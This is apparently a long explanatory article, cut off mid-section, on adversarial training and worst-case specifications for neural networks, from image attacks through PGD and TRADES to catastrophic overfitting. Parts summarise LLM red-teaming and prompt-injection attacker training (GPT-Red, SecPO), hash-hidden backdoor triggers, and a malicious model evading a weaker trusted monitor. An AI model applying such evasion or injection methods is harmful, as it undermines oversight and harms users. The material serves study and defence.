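# Training neural networks to meet behavioural specifications on hard-to-find inputs

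## What does it mean to meet a specification on inputs that are hard to find?

A neural network can behave correctly on every input tested so far and still fail on others. Training a network to avoid such failures is a separate problem from making it accurate, because standard training does very little to correct behaviour that hardly ever occurs. Work on this problem began largely with image classifiers and now extends to language models and game-playing programs, using tools from formal verification and cryptography.

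A neural network is a function f that turns an input x, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output f(x), such as a label or the next word. The output also depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, engineers choose a loss, a number that is high when an output is bad and low when it is good, and compute it on a batch of examples. The training program then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short step the opposite way. Repeating this process many times, called gradient descent, lowers the average loss over inputs drawn from a particular distribution, called the training distribution.

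A specification is a yes/no test of whether a model's output is acceptable for a given input. A violation is an input paired with an output of the model that fails the test. Some specifications can be checked with a line of code, such as a rule that replies must stay under 2,000 words. A specification need not cover everything people want from a model. A chatbot that answers every question with "I don't know" meets a specification that forbids giving dangerous instructions, but it is useless. In practice, the aim is a model that does well on the ordinary loss and never violates the specification.

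### Average and worst case

A model can have low average loss and still fail to meet its specification. Suppose its loss is 1 on ordinary inputs and 1,000 on one input in a billion. These failures add only a millionth to the average. A training run that draws a million inputs has about a one in a thousand chance of including any of them, so they will most likely never affect the gradient. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) attribute to this averaging the highly undesirable outputs that language models still produce on a small set of rare inputs.

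Under the stricter worst-case standard, no input in the allowed set may lead to a violation, however improbable that input is. Not every product needs to meet this standard, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a way to tell when an average-case standard is enough.

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. If the inputs change and the model starts to make mistakes, its operators add the mistakes to the training data and the model adapts before they do much harm in total. This is a strong condition, because it requires, among other things, that no AI system can quickly corrupt the training process or seize control of resources.

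Formally, let ρ be the largest difference in value that a single decision can make, and let k be the number of decisions the system takes before retraining can catch up. The goal is for the system's total value over T decisions to fall short of a well-aligned system's by at most a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the allowed shortfall per decision shrinks as T grows. The bound is useful only if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. If one decision can destroy everything at stake, the system could do so and still meet the bound. Christiano admits that the argument has a gap even for low stakes, because the √T guarantee has been proved for convex losses (bowl-shaped ones, with no local minimum above the global minimum), and neural network losses are not convex.

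The remaining case is high stakes, where a failure does its harm before anyone can retrain the system. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Christiano described a system that works well on its usual inputs but sets out to kill everyone in one of every quadrillion decisions. Its average performance is excellent, but it can still fail if the world changes and the triggering inputs become common, or if it makes enough decisions that a rare triggering input comes up.

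People can disagree about where high stakes begin, and a specification can encode different views. Parulekar and Liu list autonomous vehicles among the uses where even one failure can be unacceptable. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur, and counts a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as undesirable but not catastrophic.

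### What clean tests establish

The obvious way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and count violations. If a model violates its specification with probability p on each query, then n independent tests find no violations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability equals 0.05 when p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. At any higher violation rate, the tests would find at least one violation with probability above 95%, so n tests without a violation give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate.

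For 10,000 clean tests the bound is 0.0003, which still allows up to 300,000 violations in a billion queries, though the true number may be zero. Lowering the bound to three violations in a billion queries takes a billion clean tests, and strictly speaking the count starts again whenever retraining changes the weights. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. Christiano's one-in-a-quadrillion system would run for about 2,700 years, on average, before failing if it made a billion decisions a day, and for less than three years if it made a trillion.

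Developers run into this limit in practice. OpenAI estimates how often its models misbehave by running them on conversations that resemble real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that this method loses resolution once a behaviour is rare enough. Wu and Hilton (2024) note in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that when the probability is far below 1/n, the rate observed in n samples is almost always zero, which makes it impossible to distinguish one in 10¹⁰ from one in 10²⁰. To get known probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion for their experiments, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, which was feasible because the models had at most four layers.

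The 3/n bound also assumes that the tests and the later queries come from the same distribution, which is often false. Someone trying to break a model does not draw inputs at random, so 10,000 random tests without a failure give no bound on the failure rate for that person's inputs.

### Three ways for an input to be hard to find

A hard-to-find input is one that makes the network violate its specification but that sampling or practical search is unlikely to find. Inputs can be hard to find for different reasons, which call for different remedies.

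An input may be hard to find because it is rare in the distribution that testers sample from, but it may be common in another. A string that occurs once in a billion ordinary conversations may occur every day after somebody posts it online as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its restrictions). A rare input may also be easy to find by deliberate search. One of Wu and Hilton's methods uses gradients to estimate which replacement words would push the model towards the unwanted output, so it finds failures in far fewer attempts than random sampling.

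An input can also be hard to find because there are too many possible inputs to search. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so there are about 7 × 10⁴⁶ possible ten-token inputs. A machine that checked a billion of these every second would need about 2 × 10³⁰ years. Any practical search must therefore follow clues, such as a score that rises as the input gets closer to causing a failure, and it will miss failures that produce no such clue. Searches are also limited by resources, and the Alignment Research Center notes that users may put more resources into the search than the developer's red team, the people or programs assigned to provoke failures before release.

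In the hardest case, finding the input means solving a computational problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently, and even complete knowledge of the weights may not help. The Alignment Research Center imagines a model that acts catastrophically whenever its input encodes a solution to a particular logical formula, made of many short clauses that must all hold at once. A proposed solution is quick to check, but finding one, or proving that none exists, is believed to be infeasible for large formulas in the worst case.

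The trading firm Jane Street built a network with this property and published it as a puzzle. Solvers received the whole network, including its weights, and had to work out what it did. The network outputs 0 for almost every short text, including the sample input, "vegetable dog". If the specification is "the output is always 0", solving the puzzle means finding an input that violates it.

The designers had set the weights by hand, all of them whole numbers, so that the layers carry out MD5. This is a hash function, a fixed recipe that scrambles a text into 16 bytes, with no known practical way back from the bytes to the text. The final two layers compare the result with 16 target bytes built into the network. For each byte v and target x they compute

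ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero. The expression equals 1 when v = x and 0 for any other whole number. The last neuron adds up the sixteen results and subtracts 15, which leaves a positive value only if all sixteen bytes match. Gradients are no help, by design. Changing one letter of the text scrambles the whole hash, so there is no such thing as getting warmer.

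A university student named Alex tried to solve the network mathematically. He rewrote it as an integer program, a system of linear constraints over whole numbers, and merged redundant nodes to reduce their number from about 2 million to 75,000, but the solver did not finish. He then worked out the range of values each node could take and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for true/false settings that satisfy a logical formula. In a day it cut 200,000 variables to 20,000, but then it made no further progress.

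Alex made progress by thinking about the puzzle's designers instead. If a puzzle has an answer that no solver can find, it probably contains a well-known irreversible function, and this network's layer widths repeated in 32 identical blocks, as a hash function's would. He compared the network's internal values with the output of common hash functions and found that MD5 matched, but he still could not invert it. He spent days on a bug that made the network compute wrong hashes for long inputs, but it didn't help him find the answer. The designers had left hints that the answer was two lower-case English words separated by a space, so he tried guessing pairs. A list of the 10,000 most popular words was too short, but a larger list produced the answer.

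*Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), a solver's write-up, gives the phrase as "bitter lesson" and describes it as the only input the network accepts. That is very unlikely, because there are 2²¹⁷ strings of 31 ASCII characters and only 2¹²⁸ possible hashes. An enormous number of other strings should therefore have the target hash, though nobody has a practical way to compute one. If the network were retrained to output 0 on "bitter lesson", it would still accept all the others.

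People designed this network, so it proves that a violation can be hidden behind a hard computation, but it is little evidence of whether gradient descent would produce one without anyone intending it. Someone who controls the training could plant such a violation on purpose, which is the idea behind cryptographic backdoors.

### Where the specification comes from

This all assumes that someone can recognise a violation when shown one. Christiano makes the same assumption when stating the high-stakes problem, which is to build a system that never causes a catastrophe, even on unfamiliar inputs, given that you can detect a catastrophe if one occurs. The assumption separates the difficulty of training a model to follow a rule from the difficulty of choosing the right rule. If a model fails and nobody had a clear rule, we can't tell whether the training was weak or the rule was wrong.

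The rule can come from a detector, which is a program or model that decides whether an output is a violation. A short program is enough for simple properties. Eshra and colleagues count the tokens in a response to catch excessive length, and compute the share of distinct word sequences to catch repetition. But no short program can recognise harm in something like a dangerous engineering plan. For this, the Alignment Research Center's default proposal is to have a weaker but trusted model examine the stronger model's output. The weaker model would get more time to think, and could question the stronger model about each part of the plan, run its own experiments, and flag whatever it did not understand.

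This arrangement fails if the stronger model can tell which harmful plans the weaker model has no chance of recognising, because a malicious model then passes as a safe one. The weaker model may also mistake harmless outputs for catastrophes, and these false alarms can obscure the real ones. The Center nevertheless thinks researchers are more likely to fail at estimating the risk of rare violations than at finding a definition of catastrophe worth using.

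A good detector can sometimes make training unnecessary by blocking every bad output. But the Center's set-up assumes that running the detector on every output would take too many resources, and in some emergencies blocking an action is itself disastrous because no safe alternative exists. In those cases the model has to meet the specification without the detector's help.

In 2018 Christiano listed three approaches to that goal. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains on them. Verification tries to prove that no input causes a violation. Transparency means examining the model's internal computation to learn when it would fail. He thought all three were very difficult and saw them as complementary.

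## How does training on searched-for failures work?

Adversarial training, the first approach on Christiano's list, grew out of work on image classifiers. Researchers found that a deliberate search easily uncovered failures in these classifiers that were hard to find by random sampling.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network mislabel it. Their search kept the change small while lowering the network's loss on a chosen wrong label. It succeeded on every image they tried, usually with changes too slight to see, and they called the altered images adversarial examples. For one network that read handwritten digits, changes with a typical size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors, so random sampling around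 each image would have found no failures.

They then trained a digit network on a mixture of ordinary images and adversarial examples, regularly replacing some of the adversarial examples with new ones. The network's test error fell below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a penalty on large weights. Both figures are for ordinary images, so they do not measure whether the network had become harder to fool. The improvement appeared only when the team generated adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer.

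### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single optimisation problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, L for the loss, and S for the set of changes δ that an attacker may make. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the developer chooses weights that keep this largest loss low on average over the training distribution.

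For images, S is usually a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. The most common version lets every pixel change by at most ε, for example 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale. The specification requires the model to give every image in the ball the same label as the original.

This objective takes the worst case over the allowed changes to each input, but averages over the inputs themselves. With the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct label, any wrong answer has a loss of at least ln 2 ≈ 0.69. An average worst-case loss of 0.007 therefore guarantees that at most about 1% of inputs have an allowed change that leads to a wrong answer, but it doesn't rule out such inputs entirely.

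### One round of training

Mądry and colleagues ran one of their main experiments on CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. In each round, the training program draws a batch of labelled photographs and picks a random starting point in the norm ball around each one. It holds the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to raise the loss. It moves every pixel by 2 in that direction. If a pixel ends up more than 8 from its original value, the program moves it back to the limit, a correction known as projection. In symbols, one step is

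xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π is the projection. The program takes seven such steps. This is projected gradient ascent, although most papers call it projected gradient descent, or PGD, because raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.

The program then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered photographs with their original labels, and moves the weights a short step to lower the loss. It discards the altered photographs, since the updated network may fail on different ones, and starts again. Each search step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so seven search steps per update make training take roughly eight times as much computation.

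### A case that can be solved by hand

For a linear classifier, the inner search has an exact solution. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the sum times the correct label, so it is positive when the output is correct, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

Suppose the weights are (2, −1), the input is (1, 0.5) and the correct label is +1. The margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5. An attacker who can move each coordinate by up to ε = 0.3 will lower the first, because its weight is positive, and raise the second, because its weight is negative. This gives the input (0.7, 0.8), whose margin is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6. In general, the attacker can reduce the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, written ε‖w‖₁, which here is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

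The formula depends on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. If the attacker can move the input a straight-line distance of 0.3 in any direction, they can lower the margin by 0.3 times the length of the weight vector, or 0.3 × √5 ≈ 0.67. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) derives the same kind of exact solution for linear regression, measuring the weights with the dual of whichever norm limits the attacker.

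One weight update at the worst input, with the loss ln(1 + e^(−margin)) and a step size of 1, moves the weights to about (2.25, −0.72) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.6 to 1.0. An update at the original input would raise it only to 0.8, partly because the loss, and so the gradient, is smaller there.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses the linear case to explain why tiny changes to an input can cause errors. Since ‖w‖₁ sums the absolute values of all the weights, small changes to hundreds of pixels can add up to a large change in the output. The paper's linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s made errors on 1.6% of ordinary images and on 99% of images altered by up to 0.25 per pixel.

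They proposed to attack neural networks as if they too were linear near each input. This takes a single step of full size:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The method needed little enough computation to use throughout training. When a digit network was trained with half the weight of the loss on ordinary images and half on images altered by this method, its error on altered images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on images with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86% to 90% of images altered by the method. Random noise usually pushes the output up about as much as down, so most noisy images are no harder than the originals.

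### From one step to many

A network can learn to resist a weak search without becoming robust. When Mądry and colleagues trained a large CIFAR10 network on a one-step attack, it classified 95.1% of images correctly under that attack, but none under PGD attacks with seven or twenty steps.

Training on PGD attacks gave much better results. The table compares three versions of the same network, with attacks allowed to change each pixel by up to 8. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test images, and robust accuracy is accuracy after an attack replaces each image with the worst altered version it finds.

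| Training of the CIFAR10 network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, one-step attack | Robust accuracy, 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

On handwritten digits, with each pixel changed by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, their PGD-trained network kept 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step search from one starting point and 89.3% against 100-step searches from each of 20 starting points. Such figures are upper limits on accuracy against a perfect attacker, who might find failures that the search missed.

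To test how much PGD was missing, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at many different places, but the final losses were very similar, and none was far above the rest. This is good evidence that gradient-based search is reliable on these networks. It does not rule out isolated failures that no gradient leads to, as they acknowledge, and Jane Street's hash network contains such failures.

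### Why train at the worst input?

The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, but the worst input depends on the weights and changes when they do. It is not obvious that an update that ignores this dependence still lowers the worst-case loss.

Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when it can. Let φ(θ) be the largest loss over the allowed changes to one input. Suppose that the allowed set is compact (for a norm ball, this means that it is bounded and includes its edge), that the loss has a gradient in the weights, and that this gradient varies continuously with both the weights and the change. If there is a single worst change δ*, then

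∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y).

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst input. We can check this in the linear example, where the worst-case margin is w·x − 0.3‖w‖₁. Its gradient with respect to the weights is (1, 0.5) − 0.3 × (1, −1) = (0.7, 0.8), which is the worst input found earlier.

Real networks do not satisfy these conditions. The ReLU function has a kink at zero, so the loss is not smooth everywhere, but Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. More seriously, PGD may stop at a local maximum. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem then does not strictly apply, though adversarial training seems to work well anyway. Mądry and colleagues argue that a local maximum is the true maximum within some smaller region. The update therefore makes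 progress against an attacker confined to that region, which is a much weaker guarantee.

How much this matters depends on how far the search falls short of the worst input. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) proves that training still converges when the inputs are only approximately the worst, under assumptions that include a smooth loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that if the search finds a poor enough input, it can point the weight update in a misleading direction, and notes that in practice people stop the search early.

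Even when the search is perfect, a training update can raise the worst-case loss if several inputs tie for worst. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that the gradient at one of the tied inputs may not give a direction that lowers the worst-case loss, contrary to a claim by Mądry and colleagues. Volkan Cevher, one of the team, gives a counterexample in the talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. A model has one weight w, an attacker picks δ between −1 and 1, and the loss is wδ. The worst-case loss is |w|, which is lowest at w = 0, where every δ gives the same loss. If the search returns δ = 1, the gradient is 1 and the update lowers w, say to −0.1. The attacker can then pick δ = −1, so the worst-case loss rises from 0 to 0.1. A safe update has to lower the loss at all the tied inputs.

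Latorre and colleagues built a training method on this corrected reading, and on CIFAR10 it made networks robust faster in the early stages of training. Standard PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU and batch normalisation (a common way of rescaling values between layers), and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why. The theorem is therefore a good reason to try the method, but the evidence for using it on real networks comes from experiments.

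### Separating accuracy from stability

The min-max objective combines two kinds of failure. A model may get the original image wrong, or it may get the original right and a nearby image wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, proved that the robust error is exactly the sum of these two rates, and proposed a method called TRADES that gives each its own term:

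min over f of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where x′ ranges over the norm ball around x. The first term is the ordinary loss, which rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The second is large if some nearby input gets a very different output from the original, so it rewards outputs that stay stable. It does not use the correct label y, and developers can compute it on unlabelled images. The inner search has to start slightly away from x, because at x itself the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

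The factor 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to accuracy. On CIFAR10 with a medium-sized network, increasing it from 0.1 to 1 raised robust accuracy from 26.5% to 44.7% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 87.0%. At 5, robust accuracy was 50.6% and clean accuracy was 81.7%. With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. Later methods have improved on these figures.

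Zhang and colleagues illustrate the two extremes with points on a line whose correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that learns every stripe makes no ordinary errors, but an attacker can always change its answer by moving a point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. TRADES approaches the first classifier as 1/λ shrinks to zero and the second as 1/λ grows without limit.

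The first classifier's error is 100% even though its answers on the moved points are correct, because the definition gives each moved point the label of the point it came from.

### From norm balls to any input

Goodfellow and colleagues described adversarial training as learning with a labeller that copies labels from nearby points. Copying labels is reasonable when the changes to an input are too small to matter to a person, but it stops being reliable as larger changes are allowed. If an attacker can change every pixel by half the brightness range, they can turn any image the same uniform grey, and no classifier can recover the original label.

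A small norm ball also leaves out most of the ways a model can fail. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini, Christiano and colleagues (2018) point out that a defence against small pixel changes does not protect against small rotations. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. Each model had to answer "bird" or "bicycle" or abstain, and an attack succeeded if the model confidently gave the wrong answer. The submitted images did not have to be close to a labelled original whose label could be reused, so human judges had to agree unanimously on what each one showed. To rule out models that always abstained, the organisers required 80% accuracy on a private set of ordinary images.

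Human judges are too slow for training, which may need a verdict on millions of inputs. A commenter on the essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* adds that people can be fooled by adversarial examples too, so their verdicts on strange inputs may be wrong. For open-ended text there is often no single correct output to use as a label anyway. Training therefore needs a detector r(x, y), which takes an input x and the model's output y and scores how likely the pair is to be a violation. The goal becomes

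min over θ of max over π of E[ r(x, y) ],

where π is the attacker's method of writing inputs. Developers have to reward useful answers as well.

Gradient ascent on pixels does not carry over directly to text, because words can't be changed by small amounts. A second language model can do the search instead. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write half a million questions for a chatbot and used a classifier to flag offensive replies, which found 18,444 failures (3.7%). They then trained the question-writer on the classifier's score using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. In the most aggressive setting, over 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The search had mostly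 narrowed to one weakness. A penalty for straying too far from the original question-writer kept the questions more varied but produced fewer failures.

OpenAI has since trained attackers of this kind on a much larger scale. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker that learns to write prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task, such as a web page. A set of rules, instead of a norm ball, limits the attacker. It can change one tool response or a few unprotected files, and automatic checks give it zero reward if it breaks the rules. Otherwise its reward depends on whether the attack achieved its goal, such as leaking private data. The defending models train at the same time and are rewarded both for resisting the attack and for finishing the user's task, so they lose reward if they refuse to do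 anything.

Failures are harder for the detector to find in long outputs. A language model writes one token at a time, and *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that a model that always opens with a refusal looks safe in ordinary tests. Those tests do not show whether the model would stop if it had already begun a harmful answer.

Detector errors also affect training, a problem that rarely arises when a label is copied from an input to a slightly altered version of it. Perez and colleagues note that people can check false alarms by hand, but that missed violations leave whole types of failure undiscovered. Lowering the detector's threshold catches more violations but also produces more false alarms. If the detector's verdicts drive training, false alarms teach the model to avoid harmless answers, and an attacker gets no reward for finding a violation that the detector misses. Using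 the same detector to evaluate the trained model hides these errors. *MAGIC* (2026), which trains an attacker and a defender together, uses the safety classifier Qwen3Guard to supply the training reward and, by default, to judge the finished model. Any harmful reply that Qwen3Guard consistently fails to recognise would go uncorrected in training and then count as safe in the results.

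## Why is the worst-case objective hard to optimise?

Adversarial training can fail to produce a robust model even if the detector never makes mistakes. The min-max objective is to minimise the loss on the worst allowed inputs, but training can only use the inputs that its search finds. Training also changes the weights in small steps, which may not lead to a robust model even if one exists.

### Failures that never enter training

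A failure that never appears in training contributes nothing to the gradient. In a run of 100 million inputs, a failure that occurs on one in a million inputs appears about 100 times, but a failure that occurs on one in a trillion has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing at all.

A larger penalty does not solve this. If developers multiplied the loss on such failures by a trillion, the failures would greatly affect the average loss over the whole distribution. But in 9,999 runs out of 10,000, the training program would never compute the penalty, and the weights would end up exactly the same.

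The inner search can find rare failures without waiting for them to turn up, but training directly targets only the failures it finds. Training may also correct failures the search missed, because each update changes the model's output on many inputs at once. The objective does not guarantee this, and in practice it often doesn't happen.

In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested Meta-SecAlign, a defence that trains a language model to ignore prompt injections written from a fixed template. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the defence cut the success rate of ready-made injections from 98.1% to 1.8%. They then let an attacking program revise its injections up to 800 times per test case, and at least one attempt succeeded in 89.1% of cases. Some of the increase comes from the extra attempts, since the ready-made test used only six templates per case, but the defence had clearly left most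 of the failures in place.

### Models that defeat the search

If the inner search is weak, a model can reach a low training loss either by giving correct outputs on all the allowed inputs or by changing so that the search no longer finds the inputs it still gets wrong.

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that training on one-step attacks has two kinds of solution. The network can become robust, or it can remain vulnerable to harmful input changes while its loss curves so sharply near each input that the gradient there is a poor guide to them. Both solutions have a training loss near zero, so minimising that loss does not favour the robust one.

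They found this effect in Inception v3, an image classifier that other researchers had trained on one-step attacks using ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They compared the changes chosen by one-step and many-step attacks, using a similarity score that is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The average score was 0.13 for an ordinary Inception v3 and 0.02 for the adversarially trained one. The gradient's average size was larger in the adversarially trained network (0.17 against 0.10), so the gradient had not vanished, but it had become less informative.

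One-step attacks computed on the trained network made it misclassify 26.6% of images. Attacks computed on a different, ordinary network made the trained network misclassify 36.3%. An attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the 26.6% figure overstated the network's robustness.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are not useful for finding its failures, although the failures are still there. A defence's design can cause it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these processed the image with a step that had no usable gradient, and others made random changes to the image or passed it through a very long computation.

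To attack a defence with a step that has no gradient, they ran the step as usual but used the gradient of a similar smooth function in its place. With this and related methods, they broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partially. They found no sign of masking in Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which kept 47% accuracy under attack.

They also listed warning signs of masking. One-step attacks may do better than many-step attacks, random sampling may find failures that gradient search misses, or an attack may still fail on some images when it can change them without limit, which should be enough to fool any classifier. These checks can expose a bad search, but a model that passes them may still have failures that gradient search can't find.

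### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training needs far less computation than PGD, and *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) found that it can work if the search starts from a random point in the norm ball instead of the original image. The table gives the paper's results on CIFAR10, with pixel changes of up to 8. The test attack took 50 steps from each of ten random starting points.

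| Inner search during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8 from the original image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 minutes |
| One step of 8 from a random point | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 10 from a random point | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 minutes |
| One step of 16 from a random point | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 minutes |
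| Seven-step PGD | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 minutes |

The successful one-step runs produced real robustness rather than merely masking gradients, so a weak search can be enough. Wong and colleagues used a solver to calculate exactly what share of images small digit-reading networks would classify correctly under every allowed change. With pixel changes of up to 0.1 on a 0-to-1 scale, the share was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training.

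In the failed runs, robust accuracy suddenly fell to zero in the middle of training, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded one such collapse, in which accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch (one pass through the training data). In a repeat of the run with frequent checkpoints, most of the fall took only 75 batches.

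Between two checkpoints 100 batches apart, robust accuracy fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The usual training records showed no sign of this collapse. Pan also kept a running average of the weights, and the averaged weights stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5%, but removed about three quarters of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, gradient descent does little to move the weights back towards the robust average.

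Researchers have proposed several explanations for what changes inside the network. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) suggests that gradients at different points in the norm ball stop pointing in similar directions. Penalising this misalignment prevented the collapse but made one-step training about three times slower. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that a collapsed network had almost completely lost the features it once shared across several classes.

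According to *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), the network learns to treat the attack's pattern as a trigger. This fits an odd result from Mądry and colleagues, who found that a network trained on one-step attacks was more accurate on attacked images than on ordinary ones. The attack uses the correct label to compute how to change the image, so the change can reveal the label. These explanations may describe different parts of the same event, and the experiments do not show which part comes first.

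Pan tests the model against a ten-step attack after every epoch and, if robustness has dropped, goes back to the averaged weights. Pan applied this remedy to an improved one-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR10 runs. With the remedy, no runs ended in collapse, and they reached 50.5% accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The remedy doesn't work for the simplest one-step method, because its averaged weights eventually drift too. It also requires a stronger attack than the one used in training, which can't detect the collapse.

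### Robust overfitting

PGD training avoids the sudden collapse, but training for too long can gradually reduce robust accuracy on new inputs. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, called this robust overfitting. In ordinary deep learning, by contrast, developers can usually train for a long time without harming accuracy on new inputs. On CIFAR10, robust accuracy on test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after a planned cut in the size of the weight updates, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5% when training continued.

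Larger networks did better overall, but robust accuracy still fell late in training at every size tested. The simplest remedy was early stopping, which meant measuring robust accuracy on 1,000 set-aside images during training and keeping the weights that scored best. For a smaller CIFAR10 network, this gave 53.1% on test images. At the end of training, penalties on large weights gave at most 47.0%, hiding part of each image gave 51.2%, and blending pairs of images gave 50.9%. Only adding unlabelled images and stopping early did clearly better than early stopping alone, at 59.8%.

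This changes how we should read earlier comparisons between methods. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage over ordinary PGD training, almost ten percentage points of robust accuracy, came from when its developers stopped training. When Rice and colleagues stopped ordinary PGD training at its best point, using the same kind of network and attack as TRADES, it reached 57.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the 56.6% reported for TRADES. When they ran TRADES to the end of training, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

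One explanation is that the network memorises accidental details of its training images. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examined test images that a network classified robustly when its robustness peaked but not at the end of training. The final network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy fell steeply as the attack on them grew stronger. It seems to have kept the useful features but also learned noise that an attacker can exploit. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a related account, which links overfitting to a sudden jump in confidence on particular training images, both original and altered.

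Later remedies give some examples more weight than others, or smooth the network's weights. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) instead changes the objective to guard against an unrepresentative training set as well as altered inputs. Early stopping is still hard to avoid in ordinary PGD training, and it relies on the attack used to measure robustness. If that attack misses a type of failure, developers may keep the wrong weights.

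### Cycling between attacker and defender

In ordinary training, a small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss on that batch. With two opposing players, each can take a step that improves its own objective, yet both can end up further from the solution.

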